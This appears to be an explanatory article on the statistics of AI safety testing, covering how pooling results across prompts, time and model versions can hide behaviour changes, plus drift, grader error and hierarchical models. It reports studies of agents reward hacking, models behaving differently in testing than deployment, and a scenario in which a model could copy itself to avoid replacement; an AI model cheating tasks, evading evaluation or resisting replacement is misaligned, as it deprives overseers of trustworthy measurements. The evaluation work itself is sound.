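# Combining AI safety test results across prompts, time and model versions, and the behaviour changes this can hide

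## Contexts, behaviour rates and the assumption that a model stays the same

AI developers and outside testers measure a language model's safety largely by giving it a task hundreds or thousands of times and judging whether each response shows some unwanted behaviour. The result is a rate, such as the share of runs in which the model helped with a weapon or cheated on its task. More runs make the rate more precise, and the easiest way to get more is to combine runs from different prompts, weeks or model versions. This works if the model behaved the same way in all of them. If it didn't, the combined rate can stay the same while the model gets worse on some prompts or in some versions.

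Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety test results that the security company opened in December 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% for reward hacking. Reward hacking is when an agent (a model that acts through tools) passes the check on a task by taking a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. The 0.8% is the mean of the rates in 25 scenarios, weighted equally. The mean would be the same if the agent cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, in 10% of runs in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

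Anyone planning to use the agent for work like that one scenario would want to know which it is. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five runs of each variant. The company publishes its data per model and per environment, which gives readers more detail than the headline figure, but not much more. The result for an environment with several scenarios is itself an average, and five runs are very few. An agent that cheats 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of not cheating in any of five runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even the overall means are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 1.2% to 7.8%.

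### What pooling assumes

A context is a condition under which people test or use a model: a type of prompt, a period, a model version, a product or a serving provider. The behaviour rate is the probability that the model shows a given behaviour in one run in a given context. This rate is defined only relative to a set of inputs. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's accuracy as its expected score over a probability distribution of inputs, and a behaviour rate has the same form.

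Pooling means treating runs from several contexts as if they shared one behaviour rate. Separate estimation means working out each context's rate from its own runs alone. A statistics review by Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, puts both on one scale. Write the rate in context $k$ as a shared part plus a departure, $p_k = p_0 + \delta_k$. Pooling sets every $\delta_k$ to zero, and separate estimation leaves them all free. (Partial pooling, which pulls each context's estimate some way towards the average, lies in between.)

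What does a pooled total actually estimate? Let $v_k$ be the share of test runs that come from context $k$, and $w_k$ the share of real use that falls in it. The pooled total estimates $\sum_k v_k p_k$, while the rate that users will meet is $\sum_k w_k p_k$. The gap between the two is

$$\sum_k (v_k - w_k)\,p_k .$$

Barring a coincidence, this is zero only if the behaviour rate is the same in every context or the test has the same mix of contexts as real use. Comparing two dates also requires the mix to stay fixed between them.

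If the behaviour rate is the same in every context, the pooled figure is right for each one. If the rates differ but the test has the same mix of contexts as actual use, the pooled figure is right overall but may be wrong for every individual context. Weighting 25 scenarios equally is a sensible way to rank models, but it matches actual use only for a customer who spreads work evenly across them, and presumably no customer does.

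The assumption of equal rates looks plainly false for cheating by agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A tester who ran such agents one at a time could correctly report a low rate and still learn almost nothing about how a team of them would behave. Task difficulty also matters. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of tests for agents with tools, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants.

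Changing only the wording of a prompt can change how often a model shows a behaviour. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a chess game would test its ability, and Astra used a chess engine in 20 of 20 games. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that called for the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in 0 of 5 games. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Pooling all 25 games gives a rate of 80%, which matches the rate for neither prompt.

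A larger experiment shows the same sensitivity and also a limit of estimating each rate separately. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the prompts grew stricter, but cheating rose in four of the models. A total can hide such reversals, though some of these four may be luck. The study has 1,518 transcripts, one per model, task and prompt, so each model's rate under each prompt rests on 23 runs.

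### Four reasons why a measured rate moves

This kind of luck is sampling noise, the variation that comes from having a limited number of runs. It is usually measured by the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate. For $n$ independent runs with true rate $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. People pool runs from different contexts because a larger $n$ makes this error smaller. With a true rate of 2%, 500 pooled runs give a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the same runs are split evenly over ten contexts, the standard error in each is about 2 points, as large as the rate itself.

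To test for change, testers set a threshold above which they no longer attribute a difference to noise. The test can then make two kinds of error. One is a false alarm, which reports a change when nothing has changed. Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, a convention that Kübler and colleagues follow while acknowledging that the number has no deeper meaning. The other error is missing a real change. A test's power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size.

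Pooling results across contexts can increase a test's power or greatly reduce it. Suppose a tester gives each of ten contexts 50 runs before an update and 50 after, and the behaviour rate rises from 2% to 12% in one context but stays at 2% in the others. The pooled rate rises from 2% to 3%, which is about one standard error of the difference, so a test will usually miss it. In the affected context alone, the ten-point rise is about two standard errors, even with a tenth of the data. But testing the ten contexts separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

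Input shift is a change in what users ask. It can change the overall rate of a behaviour even when the model stays the same. For example, if a hypothetical health assistant gives harmful answers to 1% of general questions and 10% of questions about medication, its overall rate of harmful answers will rise when a larger share of questions are about medication.

| Month | Medication questions, share of all | Harmful, general | Harmful, medication | Overall rate |
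|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| February | 40% | 1% | 10% | 4.6% |
| March | 10% | 1% | 15% | 2.4% |

Between January and February the overall rate more than doubles, only because more people ask about medication. The increase matters because users receive more harmful answers, but inspecting the model won't reveal its cause. The change in March is worse, even though the overall rate falls by nearly half, because the assistant has become 50% more likely to give a harmful answer about medication.

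That last change is drift: a change over time in a model's behaviour on the same inputs, sudden or gradual, announced or not. Arithmetic can separate the two. With primes for the later month, the change in the overall rate is

$$\sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,p_k \;+\; \sum_k w'_k\,(p'_k - p_k),$$

where the first sum is the input shift and the second the drift. From February to March the input shift contributes −2.7 points and the drift +0.5. The calculation needs a separate rate for each context, so a tester who kept only the totals cannot do it afterwards. Sending the same fixed set of prompts every time removes input shift by construction, at the cost of seeing nothing outside the set.

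The remaining reason a measured rate can change is the grader, the person or program that decides whether a run counts as cheating or harmful. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to find cheating in agents' transcripts. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases. Any such revision can change the measured rate even if the agents behave the same. If the true rate is $p$, and a grader catches a share $s$ of the true cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other runs, the measured rate is $sp + f(1-p)$. When the behaviour is rare, the second term can easily be larger than the first. With a true rate of 0.8% and $s$ at 90%, the measured rate is 0.7% if the grader makes no false flags, and 1.7% if it wrongly flags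 1% of the other runs.

Sometimes the rule itself is unclear, as well as how to apply it. Hoang ran the second chess prompt because "your ability" could reasonably include the model's tools, in which case the model arguably did not cheat in the first 20 games. Published rates for the same benchmark can also differ because of how cases are counted. Two earlier audits of the benchmark Kouremetis studied found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis then found it in 37.1% of successful runs under the baseline prompt. Reading these three rates as a trend would be a mistake, because they do not all use the same denominator and the auditors differed.

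One remedy is to plant known loopholes in the tasks, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does, so that a program, rather than an AI judge, can detect their use. This catches only the planted loopholes. A simpler remedy is to keep every transcript and run a new grader over the old ones, because any difference in the scores comes from the grader.

### What can change under one model name

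With noise, inputs and grader accounted for, what remains is drift, and it need not come from retraining. Programs reach a hosted model at an endpoint, the address at which a provider serves it. Providers often offer a pinned version there, a dated version that is supposed not to change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that users have had no practical way to check this, and describe many things that a provider might alter. Together with the ordinary settings of a model, they come to five layers:

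- The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A provider may train them further, for instance in response to new jailbreaks, or store them at lower precision to save money (quantization).
- The system prompt, the standing instructions that a product puts ahead of the user's message. Altered system prompts caused three incidents with xAI's Grok in 2025.
- Default settings, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of words, or how long an answer may run.
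- Routing, which decides which model answers. A provider might send requests to a lighter model at busy times, or choose a variant by the type of question.
- The serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the serving stack, the software that runs the model, and held weights, decoding settings and hardware constant. Benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 percentage points.

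A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each it computes a probability for every candidate. The temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks among them. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers. Hosted models often give different answers anyway because of the serving stack, which confuses many first-time testers.

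Rounding can lead a model to give different answers to identical requests. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changes in order to server load. It rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in random order, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same chip, gives the same bits every time. A server groups requests from several users into a batch, and its numerical routines can order their sums differently for different batch sizes, so other people's traffic can alter the last digits of the probabilities. This usually has no effect on the answer, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer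 builds on that token. In the lab's demonstration, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 were the same.

Besides batching, outputs can also vary because servers reuse earlier computations when a new request begins like an old one. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero, to a model on a dedicated machine. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. Between runs with and without reuse, 37.4% of multi-step agent tasks took a different course at 16-bit precision, and 82.5% did at four-bit precision.

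Exactly repeatable output is possible but slows the server. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a faster method, reports that adding one request that needed repeatable output to a batch of ten cut the server's total speed by 56%, compared with adding an ordinary request. It therefore describes repeatable serving as confined mostly to debugging and verification. This means one run of a hosted model at temperature zero is still only one sample, and testers still need repeated runs to estimate a behaviour rate.

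Different answers don't necessarily mean a different rate. In a set of school mathematics problems, *Same Request, Different Answer* found that reuse turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. A tester can treat that as sampling noise. The 16.6 points that Pape and colleagues measured, however, are more than sampling noise. A provider could therefore cause drift by switching engines, without changing the weights. Pape and colleagues tested fairly small models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and it is an open question how far their result applies to the largest hosted models, or to rates of cheating and harmful answers.

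## Deciding which test results to combine

True behaviour rates differ at least slightly between any two contexts, so the decision to combine results has to depend on how large the differences are compared with the noise in the data. The between-context spread, written τ (tau), measures these differences as the standard deviation of the true rates across contexts. If about two thirds of the contexts have true rates within one percentage point of the average, τ is about one percentage point.

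### The error of each choice

Suppose a tester wants to know the behaviour rate in each of a large number of contexts, with $n$ runs per context and an average rate of $p$ across contexts. A common measure of error is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the estimated and true rates, averaged over the contexts.

Pooling assigns the average to every context. With many contexts the average itself is nearly exact, so what remains is each context's distance from it, and the mean square of that distance is τ² by definition. More runs per context don't reduce it. Separate estimation has no such floor. Its error is the sampling noise, $p(1-p)/n$, which falls as runs accumulate. The two errors are equal at

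$$n^* = \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}.$$

With an average rate of 2% and a τ of 1 percentage point, $n^*$ is 0.0196/0.0001, or 196. Below about 196 runs per context, pooling has the smaller average error, even though the pooled figure is wrong for almost every context. With 50 runs, for example, a separate estimate has a standard error of 2 points, while pooling ignores real differences of only about 1 point.

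Partial pooling starts from the average $\bar p$ and moves some of the way towards the context's own observed rate $\hat p_k$:

$$\tilde p_k = \bar p + w\,(\hat p_k - \bar p), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + p(1-p)/n}.$$

The weight $w$ above minimises the estimate's mean squared error. An estimate that gives weight $w$ to the context's own data misses a share $1-w$ of the context's real departure from the average and includes a share $w$ of the sampling noise. Its mean squared error is therefore $(1-w)^2\tau^2 + w^2 s^2$, where $s^2 = p(1-p)/n$ is the sampling noise. The minimum is $\tau^2 s^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, which is less than both $\tau^2$ and $s^2$, so with the right $\tau$, partial pooling is more accurate on average than using only the average or only the context's own data. *HARP* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, proves that this kind of estimate does at least as well as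 the separate one when the rates and the noise follow normal distributions.

The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, in percentage points) when the average rate is 2% and τ is 1 point.

| Runs per context | Pooled | Separate | Partially pooled | Weight on own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.94 | 11% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.81 | 34% |
| 196 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 50% |
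| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 84% |

Partial pooling helps most in the middle rows. With 25 runs per context, pooling the contexts completely works about as well, and with 1,000, separate estimates are nearly as good.

Suppose one context shows the behaviour in 10 of its 100 runs. Partial pooling puts 34% of the weight on that 10% and the rest on the average of 2%, which gives an estimate of 4.7%. If the context instead shows the behaviour in 100 of 1,000 runs, the estimate is 8.7%. This is the same as adding 196 imaginary runs at the average rate to the context's real ones, so the first estimate is (10 + 3.9)/(100 + 196), or 4.7%.

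All of this depends on τ, which the tester also has to estimate. The observed rates vary partly because the contexts differ and partly because of noise, so the simplest way to estimate τ² is to subtract the noise variance, $p(1-p)/n$, from the variance of the observed rates. If the observed rates have a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 100 runs in each context, and noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points, then τ is $\sqrt{1.7^2 - 1.4^2}$, or about 1 point. This estimate is very poor with only a handful of contexts, and errors in it can change the results a lot. For the context with 10 bad runs in 100, a τ of 0.5 points gives an estimated rate of 2.9%, and a τ of 3 points gives 8.6%.

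### The worst context comes out too low

Partial pooling has the lowest average error across contexts, but a safety tester often cares more about the worst context. If a context's true rate is 10%, then with 100 runs the partially pooled estimate will average 4.7%, more than five points too low. The separate estimate has a standard error of 3 points but is unbiased. A developer who had decided to release the model if no context exceeded 5% would release it based on the partially pooled figure.

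Raw rates mislead in the opposite direction. If 50 contexts all have a true rate of 2% and each is run 100 times, the worst-looking one will usually show 5% or 6% by chance. The same problem occurs in clinical trials, where a drug may seem to fail in one subgroup of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) includes simulated trials of a drug that works in every subgroup but one. The raw estimates ranked that subgroup worst in only 51% of trials. They also overstated how bad the worst-looking subgroup was, and their 95% intervals for it contained the true value 81% of the time. Every partial-pooling method tested had a substantially smaller error for the worst-looking subgroup.

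So neither method gives a trustworthy figure for the worst context on its own. There are four things a tester can do about it.

The easiest option is to report the whole distribution for each context. In the example, the partially pooled estimate of 4.7% has a 95% interval from about 2.6% to 7.4%, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that the true rate is above 5%, which a reader could not tell from the estimate alone. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, report the rate of the worst single prompt and the number of prompts past a threshold, as well as the average. They ran 100 harmful requests repeatedly through OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which refused most of them more than 95% of the time. Yet there was a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the requests less than 2% of the time, and one such request is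 enough for an attacker.

A better distribution won't help if the statistical model behind it is wrong. The interval from 2.6% to 7.4% excludes the 10% that the tester saw. Under a roughly normal spread with a τ of 1 point, a context at 10% would lie eight standard deviations from the average, and even a context at 4% would produce ten or more bad runs in 100 less than 1% of the time. An observation like this is evidence that a few contexts lie much further out than the model assumes. Heavier-tailed models allow for such contexts. They pull estimates that are already near the average strongly towards it, but change extreme estimates little. The improvement can be modest. In the simulated drug trials, a heavy-tailed model (with a horseshoe prior) identified the failing subgroup 65% of the time, compared with 62% for an alternative.

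Grouping contexts by kind can improve the estimates further. If prompts about violence average 9% and all other prompts average 1%, an estimate of 10% for one prompt about violence should move towards 9%. This helps only if the groups match real differences in behaviour.

Testing the worst context again is the simplest remedy and probably the most useful for the effort. That context was selected because it looked bad in the first round, so its first result is partly bad luck. New runs don't have this selection bias. If 40 of 400 new runs are bad, the rate is 10% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and the choice of statistical model hardly matters.

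### How much prompts differ within one model

A τ of 1 point was an assumption. The experiment in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the real figure can be far larger for common behaviours. The researchers combined each of 1,357 harmful texts, from ten categories, with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarizing or explaining the text. Nine models each produced 12,213 responses, which OpenAI's automatic moderation tool labelled as harmful or harmless.

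OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses in 36% of cases and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 39%. These averages are close, but the rates for individual categories vary widely. The table shows six of the ten categories, with the published scores (harmful responses out of nine tasks) converted to percentages.

| Category of harmful text | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 81% | 67% |
| Graphic violence | 71% | 80% |
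| Sexual | 32% | 57% |
| Self-harm, intent | 32% | 58% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 33% | 7% |
| Hate | 15% | 21% |

Gemini 3 Pro is slightly worse than GPT-5.2 overall, but much better with instructions for self-harm and much worse with texts that express an intent to self-harm. The averages would hide both differences from a developer choosing a model for a mental health service. These differences also mean that a grouping of prompts that suits one model may not suit the other.

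The type of task mattered about as much. Averaged over the nine models, requests for translation produced harmful responses for 51% of the texts, while requests for posts on the text's topic did so for 7%. Models did worst on tasks that mostly rework what the user has supplied. The two effects also combine. Violent texts with translation-like tasks were among the worst pairings, and hateful texts with free writing were among the safest.

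For GPT-5.2 the standard deviation across the ten categories is about 21 points, around an unweighted average of 39%. In the formula for $n^*$, this means that pooling has the smaller error only below about five runs per category. With more runs than that, a tester who wants the rate for each category should keep the categories apart. (The unweighted average is 39% and the published one 36% because the categories contain different numbers of texts.)

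Some of this spread may come from the grader. The moderation tool matched human labels about 80% of the time on a labelled sample, and it applies a separate threshold to each category. A faithful translation of a violent text is also violent, so the tool will tend to flag it, even though a court interpreter or a historian might have good reason to want it. Chu and colleagues count the translation as a failure because professional translators' codes forbid some work of this kind. A tester who disagreed would get different rates, and quite possibly a smaller spread. Still, grading alone seems unlikely to produce a gap between 15% and 81%.

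Ordinary accuracy tests also show a large spread. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that differences between questions account for a variance of 0.040 in correct answers, and differences between AI systems for 0.004. These are standard deviations of 20 and 6 percentage points, so scores depended much more on the question than on the system.

Rare behaviours must have a smaller spread in percentage points, because rates cannot fall below zero. For GPT-5.2 in the harmful-text experiment, the spread was a little over half the average rate. If the same proportion held at an average of 2%, τ would be about 1.1 points and $n^*$ about 165 runs. That assumption is only a guess, and it would fail for a behaviour that occurs in only one context.

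A large spread is a reason to avoid pooling only when the tester wants to know about particular contexts. For a ranking of models over many kinds of work, diversity helps. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs of AI agents from 22 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). They define reliability as the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is

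$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{BM}^2/n_b + \sigma_{T}^2/N},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{BM}^2$ the variance from models being better at some benchmarks than others, $\sigma_T^2$ the task-level noise, $n_b$ the number of benchmarks and $N$ the total number of tasks. Spreading the same $N$ tasks over more benchmarks shrinks the middle term. In their projection, going from one benchmark to nine raised reliability from 0.44 to 0.75 at no extra cost in tasks. The resulting ranking is better for general use, but it says less about any one benchmark.

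### Hierarchical models in practice

Few testers would calculate $w$ by hand. They would fit a hierarchical model, which estimates the average, the spread and the rate in each context together. The UK AI Security Institute has published a tool for this, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe. Slightly simplified, its basic model is

$$k_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma).$$

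In the first part, the number of bad runs $k_j$ in context $j$ depends on the number of runs and the true rate. The second converts the rate to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, so every estimated rate stays between 0% and 100%. The third places the contexts around a common mean μ with standard deviation σ, the log-odds equivalent of τ. The tester supplies priors for μ and σ, which are distributions of values that seem plausible before the data come in. The software then finds which combinations of μ, σ and all the $\theta_j$ fit both the priors and the data.

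Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate the hierarchical model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average of all the answers is about 78%, because there are five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts the overall figure midway between the two scores, with a wide interval, which is sensible because two domains are very little evidence about performance in general.

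With thousands of questions per domain, partial pooling barely changes the domain scores, and the tester could have found the midpoint by averaging two numbers. The method is mainly useful for small samples. Luettgau and colleagues particularly recommend it for fewer than 20 results per group, which is common for agents because one task may cost hundreds of dollars to run. The prior also matters most when samples are small. In the demonstration, the prior for the spread between domains is concentrated below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, and thousands of answers easily override it. But a tester who copied that setting into a test of a rare behaviour would be making a strong assumption without noticing. At an average rate of 2%, a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a τ of only 0.2 percentage points, so a context would need about 5,000 runs before its own data got half the weight. The tester would catch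 this by following the institute's advice to simulate data from the priors before using them, and looking at the simulated rates in each context.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as performing equally if one's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. This advice is riskier, because a tester might use it to justify pooling two contexts when one has too little data. An interval from ten runs is so wide that it will contain the interval from almost any large test.

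The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also proposes hierarchical models, under the name of generalized linear mixed models. In its report AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, apply them to 22 models and three benchmarks. Their main contribution is a distinction that test reports often blur. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. With $m$ questions and $r$ runs of each, the squared standard errors are

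$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mr}, \qquad \text{generalized: } \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mr},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs of one question and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance between questions. Repeating the same questions reduces only the terms with $r$. With the variance of 0.040 between questions from the chatbot comparison, a test of 100 questions has a standard error of at least 2 points for generalized accuracy, however many times the tester repeats it.

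Safety testers nearly always want the generalized rate, because attackers won't limit themselves to the hundred prompts in the test. Two models can differ clearly on a fixed set of prompts even when the evidence that they differ on similar prompts is weak. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that this happened for some pairs of models. Dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The mixed model gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions.

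Such a model can also show whether a rate comes from a few bad prompts or from unpredictability on all of them. In NIST's data, models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles. They tended to get each table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, but their results on the same logic puzzle varied more between attempts. For a harmful behaviour, the first pattern would point to particular prompts that need fixing, and the second to a risk on every use.

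All these formulas treat each prompt as independent evidence. Test authors often write a prompt that works and then vary it, so many prompts are near-copies. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) groups prompts into clusters by similarity of meaning. It fully pools the results within each cluster to estimate one rate, then gives every cluster equal weight in the total. Because the number of clusters is unknown, the method averages over many possible numbers, giving more weight to those that fit the results better.

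They tested this on four sets of attack prompts with two small open models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, running each prompt 25 times. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, a standard error that assumes independence is too small by a factor of about 2.4. Clustering reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%. In one set, it also narrowed the gap between the models, from plain averages of 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia to about 26% and 24%. Most of the original gap came from large families of similar prompts. The models are small and old by current standards, so the size of the correction may not carry over to others, but the near-copies are in the prompt sets and will affect any model.

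Equal weights for clusters suit a tester who wants to cover many kinds of attack, but, like the equal weights for Gray Swan's scenarios, they don't reflect actual use.

When runs are expensive, a tester can also choose which prompts to run again. Kher and colleagues keep a probability distribution for each prompt's success rate. After $r$ successes in $n$ runs, it is Beta$(\alpha + r,\ \beta + n - r)$, where α and β describe the prior. Before each new run, their algorithm selects the prompt whose result should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts pass a chosen threshold. Prompts clearly above or below the threshold get few further runs.

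On two tests of agents, with 15 and 27 tasks, the algorithm needed 43–44% fewer runs than an even split. On the set of harmful requests, it saved no runs with a threshold of 95%. Almost all the refusal rates were close to that threshold, so the algorithm, like the even split, had to run nearly every prompt many times. With a threshold of 80% or lower, it saved 54–84% of runs. A tester who must show that refusals are very reliable should therefore expect smaller savings.

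A related tool stops testing a question once its estimate is precise enough. Pilditch, in *Knowing When to Stop*, combines this rule with hierarchical estimates and keeps every question eligible for more runs. In an evaluation of 200 questions with ten planned runs of each, *Knowing When to Stop* reports that the rule removed 57–97% of the runs. The combination is risky for safety tests in particular, because partial pooling uses results from other contexts to make each context's estimate look more precise, so an unusually bad context could get too few runs. The tool is deliberately more cautious when successes are rare, which should help, but a minimum number of runs per context would help more.

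### From tests to deployment

People run safety tests to learn how a model will behave in real use. Deployment is one more context, and the hardest to include. Suppose that the rate in deployment differs from the rate in testing by an amount with standard deviation $\tau_D$. The squared error of the test result, as an estimate of the rate in deployment, is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \tau_D^2 .$$

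With 10,000 test runs and a rate of 2%, the first part gives a standard error of 0.14 points. If $\tau_D$ is 2 points, the total error is about 2 points, and it would still be about 2 points after a million more test runs.

A tester cannot estimate $\tau_D$ from test results alone. The subtraction that gives τ for prompts needs observed rates from many prompts. To give $\tau_D$, it needs a pair of rates, one from testing and one from real use, for each of many models or products, all scored by the same grader. A developer that monitors its own products could collect these pairs over several releases, but outside testers usually can't. If the deployment data are missing, a hierarchical model will still produce an estimate and an interval, but both will come from the prior. Hardy and colleagues point out that hierarchical priors for leaderboards can produce a number for a comparison that the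 data barely support, but cannot connect sets of results that have nothing in common.

Evaluators usually fill the gap between test results and behaviour in deployment by assuming stationarity. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, defines this as assuming that a model behaves the same, or similarly enough, in testing and deployment. Where this assumption fails, the same test results are compatible with very different behaviour in deployment, and more tests of the same kind won't show which behaviour to expect.

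A tester can correct the part of the difference that comes only from weights. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) borrow the operational profile from software engineering, which lists the kinds of task that users bring and the share of each. They estimate a failure rate for each kind of task, with partial pooling among related kinds, and weight the rates by the profile. The weights can change the overall failure rate substantially. For example, GPT-5.2's rates were 81% for violent texts and 15% for hateful ones. At those rates, a service that handled only these texts, with four violent ones to every hateful one, would see harmful responses in 68% of cases. A service with the reverse mix would see them in 28%.

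Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also replace the single prior with a set of plausible ones and report the range of answers, which is an honest way to treat a spread that nobody has measured. They estimate the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. At a failure rate of 2%, the chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure is 13%. Their method assumes that every task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. They state that it does not apply to agents, whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

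Reweighting also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a translation test as in real translation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, split this into two assumptions, that the results carry over to new situations and that they carry over to new scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and turns its text into actions.

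Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise tests that describe a scenario and ask the model what it would do. In such a test, the model might read in a few lines that a company is about to replace it and that it has the chance to copy itself. An agent at a real company would have to piece this together from emails, chat messages and files, most of them about other things. It would then act in many small steps, each of which could look harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried out the same requests as agents, though no one had tried to trick them. In another experiment, safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks as an agent. They call the evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show how much behaviour usually differs between chat and agent tasks.

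Hardy and colleagues measured how closely two scaffolds' rankings of the same models on the same tasks matched, though they ranked models by task success, not harm. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the benchmark. Because the data included only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, adding any number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the rankings by at most about 0.1. Results from one scaffold are therefore weak evidence about another, and a company that sells access to a model cannot know all the scaffolds its customers will build.

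A few observations of real use can be more informative than a very large test. Suppose again that 10,000 test runs give 2% and that $\tau_D$ is 2 points, and that a developer grades 200 randomly chosen sessions from the product. The formula for partial pooling gives those 200 sessions about 80% of the weight. The right value of $\tau_D$ may be unknown, but the 200 sessions would get more weight than the 10,000 tests for any value above about 1 point.

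## Working out how many test runs each context needs

The number of runs a tester needs depends on the size of the change the test should detect and on whether that change affects one context or all of them. A design with enough runs to detect one of these kinds of change can be nearly useless for detecting the other.

### One bad context, or a small rise everywhere

Suppose a tester does 200 runs in each of 20 contexts before an update and 200 in each after it. The baseline rate is 1% in every context, the tester looks only for increases, and the overall chance of a false alarm must not exceed 5%. In case A, the update raises the rate to 10% in one context and changes nothing in the other 19. In case B, it raises the rate to 2% in all 20.

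The tester can pool the 4,000 runs on each side into one test, or test each context separately. Twenty separate tests at 5% each would produce too many false alarms, so the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by twenty, to 0.25% per test. The table shows the chance of detecting the change, first using the usual normal approximation and then using Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts.

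| Test | Case A, approximate | Case A, exact | Case B, approximate | Case B, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 57% | 53% | 98% | 98% |
| Separate, corrected | 89% | 90% | 38% | 6% |

(For the separate tests, the exact figures add up the binomial probabilities of every pair of counts that would raise an alarm. The pooled counts are larger, so a normal calculation with a correction for whole numbers gives the power of Fisher's test closely enough.)

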